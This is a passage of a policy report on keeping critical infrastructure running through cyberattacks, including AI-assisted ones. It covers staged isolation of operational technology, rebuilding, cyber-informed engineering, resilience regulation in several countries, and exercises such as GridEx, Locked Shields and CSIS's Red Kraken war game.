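Many plants also rely on shared services that staff rarely think about. The Australian Signals Directorate lists most of the services in the table, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) adds licensing servers. The last two columns describe typical effects, which vary by plant.

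| Shared service | What can fail after isolation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Central login system | Staff cannot log in to control computers | At once, or when a saved login expires |
| Shared storage or servers | Control software stops | At once |
| Licensing server | Software refuses to start | At the next restart or license check |
| Time source | Clocks drift apart, and event records no longer match | Over days or weeks |
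| Digital certificates | Machines reject each other's connections | When a certificate expires |
| Outside vendor | Nobody can repair a specialized device | When it first breaks |

Several of these failures develop slowly, so an operator could pass a two-hour isolation test and still lose its control software in the fifth week. The operator therefore has to combine a short test with a search for anything that expires within three months.

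Backup power, which the attackers in Ukraine targeted in 2015, needs the same scrutiny. The agencies advise that nobody should be able to control generators and backup batteries from a less critical network.

### Disconnecting in five stages

Complete isolation disrupts normal business, so the agencies recommend a plan for isolating systems in stages. Their example is a fictitious company that transmits electricity over long distances. The first two columns of the table summarize their plan, and the third lists possible ways for staff to work around each disconnection.

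| Stage | What the company cuts | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to OT for staff working remotely | They travel to the site |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from computers on the premises | They use consoles in the control room |
| 3 | All connections between OT and other systems | They enter schedules and readings by hand |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other companies' OT | They phone neighboring grid companies |
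| 5 | Every remaining outside link | They coordinate with the regional grid operator by phone or radio |

The early stages cost little and block a common way for attackers to get in. Later stages also affect other organizations, so the company has to agree on workarounds with its neighbors and the grid operator beforehand. The company may never go past stage 2, but the agencies insist that it be able to reach stage 5.

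After isolation, the control room can still open and close breakers remotely within the disconnected network, and staff do by hand only the tasks that relied on outside connections. They need full manual control only if the isolated systems themselves fail or can no longer be trusted.

### Guidance written mainly for a conflict

The agencies wrote most of this guidance with hostile states in mind. Australia's 2025 version names five groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea, and CISA published its version amid warnings of Chinese sabotage in the event of a war over Taiwan. Neither Australia's version nor the joint advice mentions AI, but the Australian Signals Directorate's announcement of the joint advice, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, cites "advanced AI" as one reason attackers are becoming more capable.

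The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is more explicit, warning that AI can automate finding and exploiting flaws and so increase the scale, speed and impact of attacks. Britain's NCSC gave a similar warning about speed and scale when it urged organizations to prepare for severe attacks, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC calls for stronger cyber readiness*.

Most of the advice works against both spy agencies and criminals with open-weight models, since neither can send commands through an unplugged cable. The joint advice to remove access progressively as the threat worsens suits an international crisis that builds over weeks, but criminals with AI tools give no such notice. An operator's first warning may be an alarm on its own network.

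AI-assisted attacks may also be far more frequent than wars. A utility that could manage one three-month isolation in a decade might struggle with ten three-day isolations in a year, each of which would interrupt business and tire staff. Frequent attacks therefore make it more important to have less disruptive early stages in the plan and to know when it is safe to reconnect.

### Who may disconnect, and how quickly

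The agencies recommend deciding in advance what will trigger each stage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says response plans should include "pre-authorized authorities," which in practice means naming the people who may order isolation without asking an executive. According to SecurityBrief UK, Britain's NCSC warns that such defensive measures need careful preparation.

The faster an attacker moves, the more authority the night shift needs. An attack as slow as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would leave time to wake a manager, but one as fast as those in Booz Allen's laboratory could reach the control network before the manager joined a call.

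The joint advice leaves open whether software should be allowed to disconnect systems without human approval. A simple model gives some idea of when it should. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, r the chance that a real attacker reaches the control network while a person is deciding, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of disconnecting for nothing. If the person always judges correctly in the end, automatic disconnection is cheaper when

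q × r × L > (1 − q) × C

Suppose L is $10 million, an unnecessary cut to remote access costs $500 in lost work, and complete isolation costs $200,000. The table shows the share of alarms that must be real before automatic disconnection pays.

| Action | Slow attacker (r = 1%) | Fast attacker (r = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut remote access | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Isolate completely | 67% | 4% |

Faster attackers greatly strengthen the case for automation, but automatic complete isolation still requires that at least one alarm in 25 be real. Where false alarms far outnumber real ones, as they did at one organization in CISA's red-team exercise, software should be allowed to cut remote access but not to isolate the whole plant. A sensible division would let software carry out stages 1 and 2, let the shift supervisor order stage 3, and require a senior manager, always on call, to order stages 4 and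 5.

Attackers can also exploit automatic isolation. If complete isolation costs a plant $200,000, an attacker can harm it just by setting off the alarm repeatedly. The best protection is to get better at running in isolation, which lowers the cost of isolating, C. An operator that loses almost nothing by disconnecting can safely let software disconnect its systems automatically.

### Rebuilding from trusted copies and spares

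Isolation does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, makes this objection in SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches 'CI Fortify' to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* and says that threats often spread through trusted connections long before a crisis response begins. An intruder could also leave malicious code that acts weeks later without any outside command.

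This is why Australia paired isolation with rebuilding. The Australian Signals Directorate considers a complete rebuild especially important when malicious code acts before or after isolation, when isolation is not fully effective, when staff doubt they can remove the intruder, or when the normal backups are missing or untrustworthy.

Cleaning a network means finding everything the intruder left. If the intruder left ten hidden ways back in and investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, they have only about a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. Replacing the software and any suspect equipment avoids that search, but only if the replacements are clean. Cleaning is especially unreliable after pre-positioning, because the intruder may have had years to hide and often uses the network's own administrative tools, which leave few traces that look unusual.

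A rebuild requires offline, tested copies of the firmware (the basic software built into a device), the settings, and the instructions for running the process. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to identify parts that take a long time to arrive or come from a single supplier, and to keep enough of them. It also recommends extra monitoring and protection for equipment that an attack could physically destroy and that would be slow to replace. The Australian guidance adds that operators should keep spares where crews can reach them quickly.

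Five crews, each rebuilding one substation a day, would take eight days to rebuild all 40 of the electricity company's substations. But if the attack had ruined ten controllers and the company had only four spares, it would have to operate six substations manually until the manufacturer delivered more.

Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about four full-time jobs, so staffing all 40 substations would take about 170 people. The company would have to staff the most important substations first and rebuild them in the same order, which is another reason to identify critical customers early.

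Rebuilding can also have hidden dependencies. Crowell & Moring report that CISA wants operators to identify recovery procedures that rely on a licensing server or the business network, since either may be unavailable. CISA also recommends that operators practice replacing compromised systems, because a written plan alone may not reveal such problems. The Canadian agency advises operators to search for remaining intruders and check patches and settings before reconnecting anything.

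Operators get less help with rebuilding than with isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* page lists a detailed guide to isolating systems but none to rebuilding them.

### Putting the worst outcome out of digital reach

An attacker may cause permanent harm before anyone disconnects or rebuilds the affected systems. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, has worked on this problem for more than a decade. Its approach, cyber-informed engineering (CIE), uses design to eliminate specific harmful consequences instead of adding security controls to a finished system. According to the laboratory, engineers can draw on far more remedies than cybersecurity tools offer, including manual controls and changes to the physical process.

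Suppose at least 100,000 liters of water an hour flow past a pump that adds a chemical, and the chemical is dangerous above 10 milligrams per liter. If the pump can deliver 5 kilograms an hour, an attacker who runs it at full speed can raise the concentration to 50 milligrams per liter. A pump physically limited to 1 kilogram an hour cannot raise it above 10 milligrams per liter, whatever commands it receives. The attacker could still raise the concentration by slowing the water, so engineers would also fit a mechanical switch that cuts the pump's power when the flow drops too low.

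Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* describes the laboratory's four-step method, known as CCE, for finding where a particular site needs such changes. At a water plant, the team would first choose the events that must never happen, such as poisoning the supply. Second, it would map everything the chemical pump depends on. Third, it would work out how an attacker could reach the pump and what the attacker would need to know. Finally, it would remove or disrupt those digital paths.

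The laboratory developed CCE to stop the best-funded attackers, not AI-assisted criminals, but the case for it has become stronger as AI gives more people similar abilities. Micah Steffenson, a manager at the laboratory, responded to Claude Mythos Preview by arguing that the most critical functions should not depend on winning an endless contest against AI-enabled attackers. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* adds that a single investment in safer design looks better as the cost of continuous defense rises. The laboratory has an interest in promoting its method, and Steffenson gives no figures, but a pump that cannot overdose the water remains safe as AI models improve.

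Dale Peterson, an industrial security specialist, was disappointed for a different reason. In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021) found that CCE was not primarily about reducing consequences, even though its promoters had long argued that a skilled state attacker will get in whatever the defender does. The method's last step supports this criticism, because removing digital paths can simply mean more prevention. An operator can check any proposed fix by asking whether it would still work if the attacker controlled every computer on the site, as the smaller pump would and a better firewall would not.

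A full CCE study also takes 9 to 12 months by the Idaho National Laboratory's (2021) estimate, longer than the current capability lag. That includes four to six site meetings of two or three days each. Small utilities will rarely get that much attention from national experts, but their engineers could still look for pumps and valves that are more powerful than the process needs.

### Cost, distance and other obstacles

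In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, says CI Fortify looks like traditional continuity planning, disaster recovery and incident response, which organizations should have adopted long ago. He is largely right, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2022) was already advising operators to isolate critical systems from the internet under imminent threat and to test manual controls.

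The scenario has become more severe. Traditional continuity plans assume short disruptions, whereas CI Fortify's scenario combines months of isolation, failed communications and an attacker already inside. Old advice can also be worth repeating if few people followed it. Many of the devices that attackers reached in the July water attacks had no separation from other parts of the network, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026).

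A more serious difficulty is that operators may not know what they depend on. James Winebrenner, who heads the network security company Elisity, told CSO Online that operators can't plan to work for months without third parties until they can list them, and that "most operators can't." Elisity has an interest in saying so, but the long list of shared services makes the claim believable. Isolation tests partly solve this problem, because disconnecting a system is a good way to find out what it depends on. Operators should begin with a small system at a quiet time, when staff can reconnect it quickly, and work up to the full test.

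Cost may be the largest obstacle. Forno expects many companies to refuse to pay for equipment that mostly sits on standby, and Winebrenner says the program lacks the operator investment it needs to work. The agencies acknowledge that isolation takes time and money to build but point out that each step reduces an operator's exposure. A utility can therefore start by practicing stages 1 and 2, which need little new equipment, and add separate switches and servers as it replaces old ones.

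CISA offers operators direct help, including pilot assessments, but its regional offices have lost many staff. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Andersen said those offices would be a priority as the agency fills 329 vacancies.

Some networks cannot physically disconnect. A power company's substations may be hundreds of kilometers apart, and an online payment service needs the internet to work. For dispersed sites, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends dedicated fiber where the operator has its own cables. Where the operator has to use a phone company's lines, the directorate recommends treating them as hostile and encrypting traffic with separate, dedicated devices. For services that must stay online, the agencies recommend stronger boundaries around vital systems and the ability to rebuild those systems quickly.

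Encryption stops an attacker from reading or changing commands on a phone company's line, but it can't keep the line working. CISA tells operators to assume that telecommunications will be unreliable, so a company that relies on encrypted commercial lines also needs its own radios or crews who can run each site locally. Otherwise, it can't control its isolated substations when the phone network fails.

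Isolated systems also miss security updates and outside monitoring. Staff have to carry files in on USB drives, which may be infected, and the machines that scan those drives may be out of date too. One partial solution is a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so outside experts can monitor the plant without being able to send anything in. The agencies recommend expert help with installation because some connections fail without a reply.

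Reconnection may be the most dangerous moment. On AISI's trend, AI models can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long after three months. A plant that reconnected after three months of isolation would therefore face more capable attackers, and its patches would be three months old. Staff should install and test the missing updates while the plant is still isolated, then reconnect in stages, restoring remote access last.

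## Laws and supervision that make continuity a duty

CI Fortify is only advice, so an operator that ignores it breaks no law. Since March 31, 2025, British banks, insurers and payment companies have had a legal duty to be able to keep disruption to their most important services within limits they set in advance. Most laws for power, water and health care require less, often only a plan and a report after an incident.

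### How the British financial rules work

The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought in the rules in March 2022 and gave firms three years to comply. Each firm first names its important business services. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines these as services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. Sending customers' payments would count, unlike running a bank's marketing website.

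The firm sets an impact tolerance for each service, measured as a length of time plus any other relevant measure. It maps the staff, computers and suppliers that the service depends on, then tests whether the service could stay within its tolerance during "severe but plausible" disruptions. If it could not, the firm must fix the weakness. The board approves the services and tolerances, so directors can't delegate those decisions to the IT department.

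The FCA requires a firm to ensure it "can remain" within each tolerance. A firm can therefore break the rule without an outage if a test shows it would recover too slowly. This lets a supervisor check before an attack whether the firm meets the target.

Supervisors acted on outages before these rules took effect. After 5.2 million Visa transactions failed in June 2018, the Bank of England used its legal powers to make Visa Europe carry out an independent review's recommendations. In 2022 regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million over a failed computer migration in 2018.

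### Setting a tolerance for payments

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has set a tolerance for disruption to payments. It expects the system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2024).

A payment company has to turn that deadline into a recovery time. Suppose payments arrive at a steady rate of r an hour, the company can process up to c an hour, and T hours remain before the daily cutoff when its systems fail. Afterwards it has to clear the backlog as well as handle new payments, so the longest outage it can bear is

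T × (1 − r/c)

A hypothetical company accepts payments from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. It receives 100,000 an hour on an ordinary day and 125,000 an hour on a payday, and it can process 150,000 an hour.

| Outage begins | Longest bearable outage, ordinary day | Longest bearable outage, payday |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 p.m. | 1 hour 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

The FCA's guidance is that firms should set tolerances with peak demand in mind, so the company should plan for the payday column. An outage that begins just before the cutoff leaves almost no time, so the company also needs a way to extend the cutoff in an emergency.

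Spare capacity can help as much as faster repairs. If the company could process 300,000 payments an hour, it could tolerate an outage of 2 hours 20 minutes on a payday afternoon instead of 40 minutes. Delta recovered slowly from the CrowdStrike update in 2024 for a similar reason, as its computers were running again long before it had cleared its backlog.

Few companies could rebuild hacked systems in two hours, so this one would need a clean standby system. Mapping is meant to show whether the standby would be available. For example, if the main and standby systems use the same login service, an attacker who controls that service can disable both.

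The FCA considers the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare plausible scenarios for such tests, along with the cyberattacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op. In March 2026, a year after the deadline, it acknowledged that many firms would find it a "complex challenge" to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack. The duty has not yet produced the ability it requires, but it does seem to have changed what firms buy, since the FCA reports investment in standby data centers and in backups that nobody can alter. This evidence comes from the FCA's review of its own rules, which used firms' self-assessments.

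### Payments that are on time but wrong

If an attacker changed the destination of 1 percent of the company's payments on an ordinary day, sending them all on time would put 12,000 in the wrong accounts. After a 2022 exercise on corrupted payment data, the Financial Policy Committee accepted that rushing to meet the end-of-day deadline might sometimes do more damage than missing it.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes how a bank's loan-approval AI can keep answering promptly while its decisions get worse. A tolerance measured only in hours would not be breached. The FCA's definition allows other measures, so the payment company could add a limit on wrong payments and stop sending payments if it cannot check them against an independent record. Water utilities need a similar limit on contamination.

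### The May 2026 statement on frontier AI

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They want boards to understand the risk and consider it when deciding whether to replace systems that vendors no longer support. They say firms should fix more flaws faster, manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, limit what an attacker can reach, and consider automated defenses. Firms should also be able to recover quickly, and the authorities refer them to examples of good recovery practice from October 2025.

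The authorities wrote in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Most of their advice is about prevention, and it sets no new recovery time or deadline.

The existing duty may still become stricter, because it covers any severe but plausible disruption and better models make more disruptions plausible. In 2024 a bank could reasonably have dismissed a scenario in which criminals took over its office network and a main supplier's in the same week. Dismissing that scenario is harder now that models have completed Zero Energy.

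The drawback is that each firm judges for itself what has become plausible. Firms also have to assess themselves only once a year, which is longer than the capability lag. The authorities could help by publishing one dated planning assumption for all firms, like a design-basis threat.

### Europe's three laws

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, is the closest to the British approach. Firms set a recovery time and a recovery point for each function, and both must be strict enough to meet agreed service levels in extreme scenarios. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, must restore critical functions within two hours.

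DORA also deals with shared suppliers. In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 technology companies for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain gave its Treasury a similar power to designate critical suppliers in 2023, as Shelby notes.

The NIS2 directive is the EU's main cybersecurity law outside finance and covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. It requires operators to have backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, but does not specify how quickly they must recover. Operators must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

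The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers hazards such as floods and sabotage, and leaves cybersecurity mostly to NIS2. Governments had until July 17, 2026, to identify their critical operators, whose main duties begin ten months after governments notify them. An operator identified at the deadline might have until May or June 2027 to comply. If the lag measured so far holds, criminals should by then have open-weight models as capable as those that completed Zero Energy.

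Directives take effect through national laws, which can be late. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for NIS2, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully adopted it.

### The British bill and Australia's law

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update regulations that already cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It would extend them to data centers, critical suppliers and managed service providers (companies that run other organizations' IT), according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7.

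The bill would require operators to manage their risks and report incidents, but it sets no minimum service level or recovery time. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that operators would have 24 hours to file a first report and 72 to file a fuller one. They would also have to report significant incidents that have not yet disrupted a service. This could reveal some pre-positioning, in which intruders wait for a conflict before disrupting a service.

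On October 19 the UK government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen, with details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If the amendment works, officials will rely less on what AI developers and security companies choose to publish.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires many operators to keep a written risk management program and send the government a board-approved report each year. Operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. As a last resort, the government can direct an operator's response to an attack. But the act sets no recovery time, and CI Fortify's three months of isolation remains advisory.

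Australia's rules for banks and insurers go much further. Since July 2025, each firm has had to set three limits for every critical operation: the longest outage it will accept, the most data it can lose, and the minimum service it will provide during a disruption. These rules come closest to a complete resilience target of all those compared here, because they cover both how much service continues and how soon the rest returns.

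### The largely voluntary American approach

The Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy has six pillars, including securing critical infrastructure and deterring adversaries. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* reports that the strategy calls compliance a "costly checklist" and aims to reduce regulation instead of setting minimum federal requirements. A 2022 law requires infrastructure operators to report incidents to CISA within 72 hours but sets no security or recovery standards. Its details were still under review in 2026.

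Binding federal cybersecurity rules cover the bulk electric system, which consists mainly of large power plants and long-distance lines, and require its operators to have tested recovery plans. The rules do not extend to local distribution, so they don't cover companies like the hypothetical one with 40 substations, or real ones such as the small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where Volt Typhoon had access for almost a year.

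Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and resilience, and review the assessment every five years. They certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but they don't have to submit the assessment or meet any standard of effectiveness. Braham, Minnesota, with about 1,700 people, is probably too small to be covered.

| Rules | Minimum service | Recovery time | Incident report | Main process |
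|---|---|---|---|---|
| British finance | Optional | Firm sets the longest disruption | Yes, under separate rules | Mapping and scenario tests |
| EU finance (DORA) | Levels the firm has agreed | Firm sets it; two hours for clearing houses | Within 24 hours | Yearly recovery tests |
| EU infrastructure (NIS2) | None | None | Within 24 hours | Backups and crisis management |
| EU critical entities | None | None | Within 24 hours | Risk assessment and resilience plan |
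| British bill | None | None | Within 24 hours | Risk management |
| Australian infrastructure | None | None | Within 12 hours if most serious | Written risk program |
| Australian finance | Firm sets it | Firm sets it | Within 24 hours if outside tolerance | Continuity tests |
| US bulk electricity | None | None | Within an hour if serious | Tested recovery plan |
| US water | None | None | Within 72 hours under the 2022 law | Assessment every five years |

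Only the financial rules require operators to set a limit on disruption, probably because supervisors already examine banks closely and can challenge a limit that looks too generous. A national water regulator overseeing thousands of small utilities would find this much harder to do. But losing water endangers people sooner than losing bank transfers, so the strictest duties do not apply to the services whose loss is most dangerous.

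### National lists of what must not fail

A government also has to decide which services to protect first. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, propose that each country designate a "Minimum Viable State," the few functions it cannot do without. The proposal is not law, and its ten authors include Estonian officials, bankers and staff of Nortal, a technology company that works for governments.

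They divide services into three tiers. The top tier can tolerate only minutes of outage and includes population registers, the control of electricity and water, emergency lines and the central bank's settlement system. The second tier, which includes taxes, ports and most of health care, can run at a reduced level for hours or days. The rest of the economy has to meet only basic security standards.

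A function belongs in the top tier only if losing it would quickly threaten something like life or public order, and only if no reduced level of service is acceptable. By that test, a waterworks with eight hours of supply in its tower might not qualify, even though the paper lists water control as an example. Such cases matter because the paper calls for the law to cap the list at a realistic length. Without a cap, every ministry has a reason to add its own services, and the list would no longer show which functions have priority.

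For each function in the top tier, the government would record what it depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it. The government would also rehearse every replacement on a published schedule, because an untested fallback can't be relied on. Estonia needed fallbacks in 2017, when a flaw in the chips of its identity cards forced it to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 of them. The country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were.

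The most contentious proposal would let a regulator suspend an unsafe service or force it onto its fallback, much as aviation regulators ground aircraft. The order would be temporary, and courts could review it. The power is useful only where a fallback already exists. A regulator could use it on a payment system with a tested alternative, but suspending a town's only waterworks would cause the outage the rule is meant to prevent.

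Rajiv Gupta described a similar Canadian project at Black Hat. It starts from a scenario, such as three months without the internet, rather than from a list. The project is unfinished, so nobody can yet check a Canadian operator against it.

Estonia's tiers set how quickly a fallback has to start, while Canada's scenario sets how long it has to last. An emergency phone line needs both requirements, because a backup that starts within a minute but runs out of fuel after three days would meet Estonia's requirement but not Canada's.

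### Binding minimums or lighter rules

CSIS argues that the United States needs enforceable minimum standards because operators already know what to do but lack the resources and the obligation to do it. The July water attacks support this view, since officials had warned utilities for years about exposed controllers and default passwords.

Supporters of lighter rules reply that checklists go out of date and take up staff time that could go into security. The British government gives similar reasons for its bill's narrow scope. A minister told Parliament, "We regulate only where we must," according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A Lords committee disagreed in November, calling the bill's baseline requirements useful but its scope limited. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin,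 2026) reports that the bill leaves out most of the public sector. In October, the Lords had also defeated the government on a demand for regular reviews of whether the law was working.

The case for binding rules is strong for a few basic controls, such as changing default passwords, because they are cheap and years of advice have not been enough. Recovery is harder to regulate with a checklist because plants differ so much. A rule could set the required result and let each utility choose its method. Braham could meet a twelve-hour limit with a hand-operated pump, while a city might need a standby plant. Such a rule might cost a small utility less than a checklist that required it to buy monitoring software.

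Political opposition in the United States has so far blocked much milder cybersecurity rules for water systems. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections. Three states and two water industry associations sued, a court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

### Who pays and who checks

Fixed costs are much harder for small utilities to bear. If a trained technician and a stock of spare parts cost $100,000 a year, that is about $4.50 for each of the 22,000 customers of Aliquippa's water authority, but about $59 per person in Braham.

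CSIS suggests easier requirements for small operators, subsidized technical help, or companies that provide security to a whole industry. Easier requirements save money but leave the same people exposed. Sharing a security company is cheaper than hiring separate staff, but it recreates the shared-supplier problem, so each utility would still need its own offline copies and someone who can run the pump.

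A utility that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting its town, which is a good argument for public funding. Taxpayers may also have to pay after an attack. Britain's budget watchdog estimates that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add more than £30 billion to government borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025).

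Insurers could enforce some standards without a new law. CSIS notes that some insurers already require multi-factor authentication, but warns that only larger companies may be able to afford good coverage.

CISA now has less capacity to help. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025, though it has since begun to rehire. It also stopped funding a center that shared threat warnings with state and local governments, and the center now charges its members. The administration argues that CISA had strayed from its core mission and that states should take more responsibility for preparedness. But states with few specialists cannot easily replace federal ones, and the cuts came shortly before AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

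Even well-funded regulators can end up checking paperwork, and the phrase "severe but plausible" allows this. The Investment Association (2024), which represents British fund managers, notes that choosing such scenarios always involves subjective judgment and that firms need not stay within tolerance in scenarios that are too severe. A bank could therefore pass by testing only mild disruptions, or by setting its tolerance at two days because it already knows it can recover in that time.

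The FCA limits the first of these tricks by requiring firms to state which scenarios they might not withstand. A supervisor can then ask why a likely attack is missing or on the wrong list. Raieste and colleagues would go further and replace self-assessment with independent audits for the most important systems.

For a water utility, the audit could be as simple as watching the night crew run the pump by hand. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Auditing each one this way every five years would take 100 inspectors, each visiting 100 systems a year.

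## Exercises, stress tests and surveys of readiness

Nobody knows how many operators could keep a vital service running through a successful attack. A few have tested part of that ability on real systems. Most of the other evidence comes from discussions of hypothetical attacks, exercises on simulated networks and opinion surveys.

### A long conflict on paper

In December 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, held a classified tabletop exercise in which participants decided how they would respond to a hypothetical prolonged cyber conflict. More than 200 people from 70 organizations took part, including federal agencies, state and local governments and private operators. "We were prepared for a cyber attack, not a cyber war," one participant said, according to MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War*.

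MITRE concluded that agreements to borrow crews and equipment from neighbors may fail in a widespread emergency, and that federal, state and private organizations could delay one another if they don't agree on what to restore first. Operators also tended to overestimate their backup communications. Many would fall back on voice calls, which may not work during a long outage. Staff also need a way to check who is calling, because AI can imitate a colleague's voice.

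MITRE also warned that fewer employees may come to work as an emergency continues. If a fifth of the hypothetical electricity company's substation staff had to stay at home, the rest could cover only 32 of its 40 substations around the clock. MITRE therefore recommended long-term support for critical workers and their families.

A tabletop can reveal that two organizations are counting on the same spare generator. It cannot reveal that the generator won't start.

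### GridEx

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, holds a much larger exercise called GridEx every two years. In November 2025, utilities spent two days responding from their own workplaces to simulated cyber and physical attacks by a hostile state. A tabletop exercise for executives followed. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

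The American Public Power Association (2025) reported that more than 370 organizations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70 percent, according to Kovacs, after reports on earlier exercises had recommended including more of them. This is progress, since small utilities have the fewest specialists. But the United States alone has about 3,000 electric utilities, so the great majority did not take part.

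NERC released its review of GridEx in March 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, it contains recommendations, a description of the scenario and participation figures. Participation figures don't measure how well organizations would cope with a real attack. Players' decisions also don't affect the actual power supply, so GridEx can test whether control room staff know whom to call and what to restore first, but not whether crews can reach 40 blacked-out substations without working phones.

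### Real controllers in Tallinn

Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defense center (CCDCOE) runs each year in Estonia, adds live attackers and real industrial equipment. In April 2026, more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations took part, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). They spent three days protecting simulated infrastructure, including a power system.

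The SANS Institute built the power plant from 69 physical industrial devices and 99 virtual machines and connected it to CCDCOE's model of a transmission grid. If one team's generator failed, the shortage affected neighboring teams. Tim Conway of SANS says the exercise teaches "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack," which is close to a definition of operational resilience.

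Some teams brought their own tools for inspecting industrial traffic, while others learned only during the exercise how little they could safely change on a running plant. SANS's technical lead says players improve every year, but he gives no scores, and SANS sells this kind of training.

It is also unclear how many players would run a power plant in a real attack. SANS describes them as almost all military, but a CCDCOE representative told Janes (2026) that they generally come from the military, government and the private sector. If SANS is right, most players work for organizations that would depend on the plant in a crisis rather than operate it.

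SANS's own staff may have given the best demonstration of a rebuild by restoring all 168 components to a verified state every night before the teams returned. They had clean copies, practiced technicians and all the equipment at hand, whereas a utility's equipment may be spread over several counties. Because of the nightly reset, no team had to run a damaged plant for weeks.

### Exercises with an AI attacker

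On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran an exercise for members of two US House committees on what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Claude Mythos, according to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in the summer of 2027. Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government.

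CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which lawmakers defended ten targets against an attacker, also called Red Kraken. Five targets were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as the software that plans shipments. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among the targets and won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side. In the first move, the lawmakers spread their defenses and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. It then attacked the logistics software and IT companies that shippers share, and finally undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo.

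The rules partly explain this result. If each side had 30 tokens, a defender who spread them evenly would have three on each target, and an attacker who moved second could win five targets by placing six on each. Real attackers can also concentrate their efforts, but the success of this tactic is an assumption built into the game. The three to five days also came from the game, so ports should not use them to set an impact tolerance.

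The last move is more useful to planners because a port whose cranes all work can still send the wrong containers if an attacker has corrupted the schedule. Drills should therefore include false data as well as system outages. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that organizers asked reporters to leave before play began, so the public account of how the lawmakers played comes from CSIS itself.

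Red Kraken chose targets but did not hack anything. In November, CCDCOE brought AI agents into hands-on training for attackers (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*). CCDCOE's representative had told Janes in April that language models had become "a massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders. CCDCOE could measure AI's effect on a service by having teams attack the Locked Shields power plant with and without AI and comparing the hours of lost power.

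### The European Central Bank's recovery test

The European Central Bank (ECB) came closer to testing recovery. In January 2024 it gave 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents to explain how they would keep operating with workarounds, restore data from backups and coordinate with suppliers.

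Of 109 banks, 28 had to carry out an actual IT recovery test and prove that it had worked, and supervisors also visited them, according to the ECB (2024). The other 81 only described their recovery on paper.

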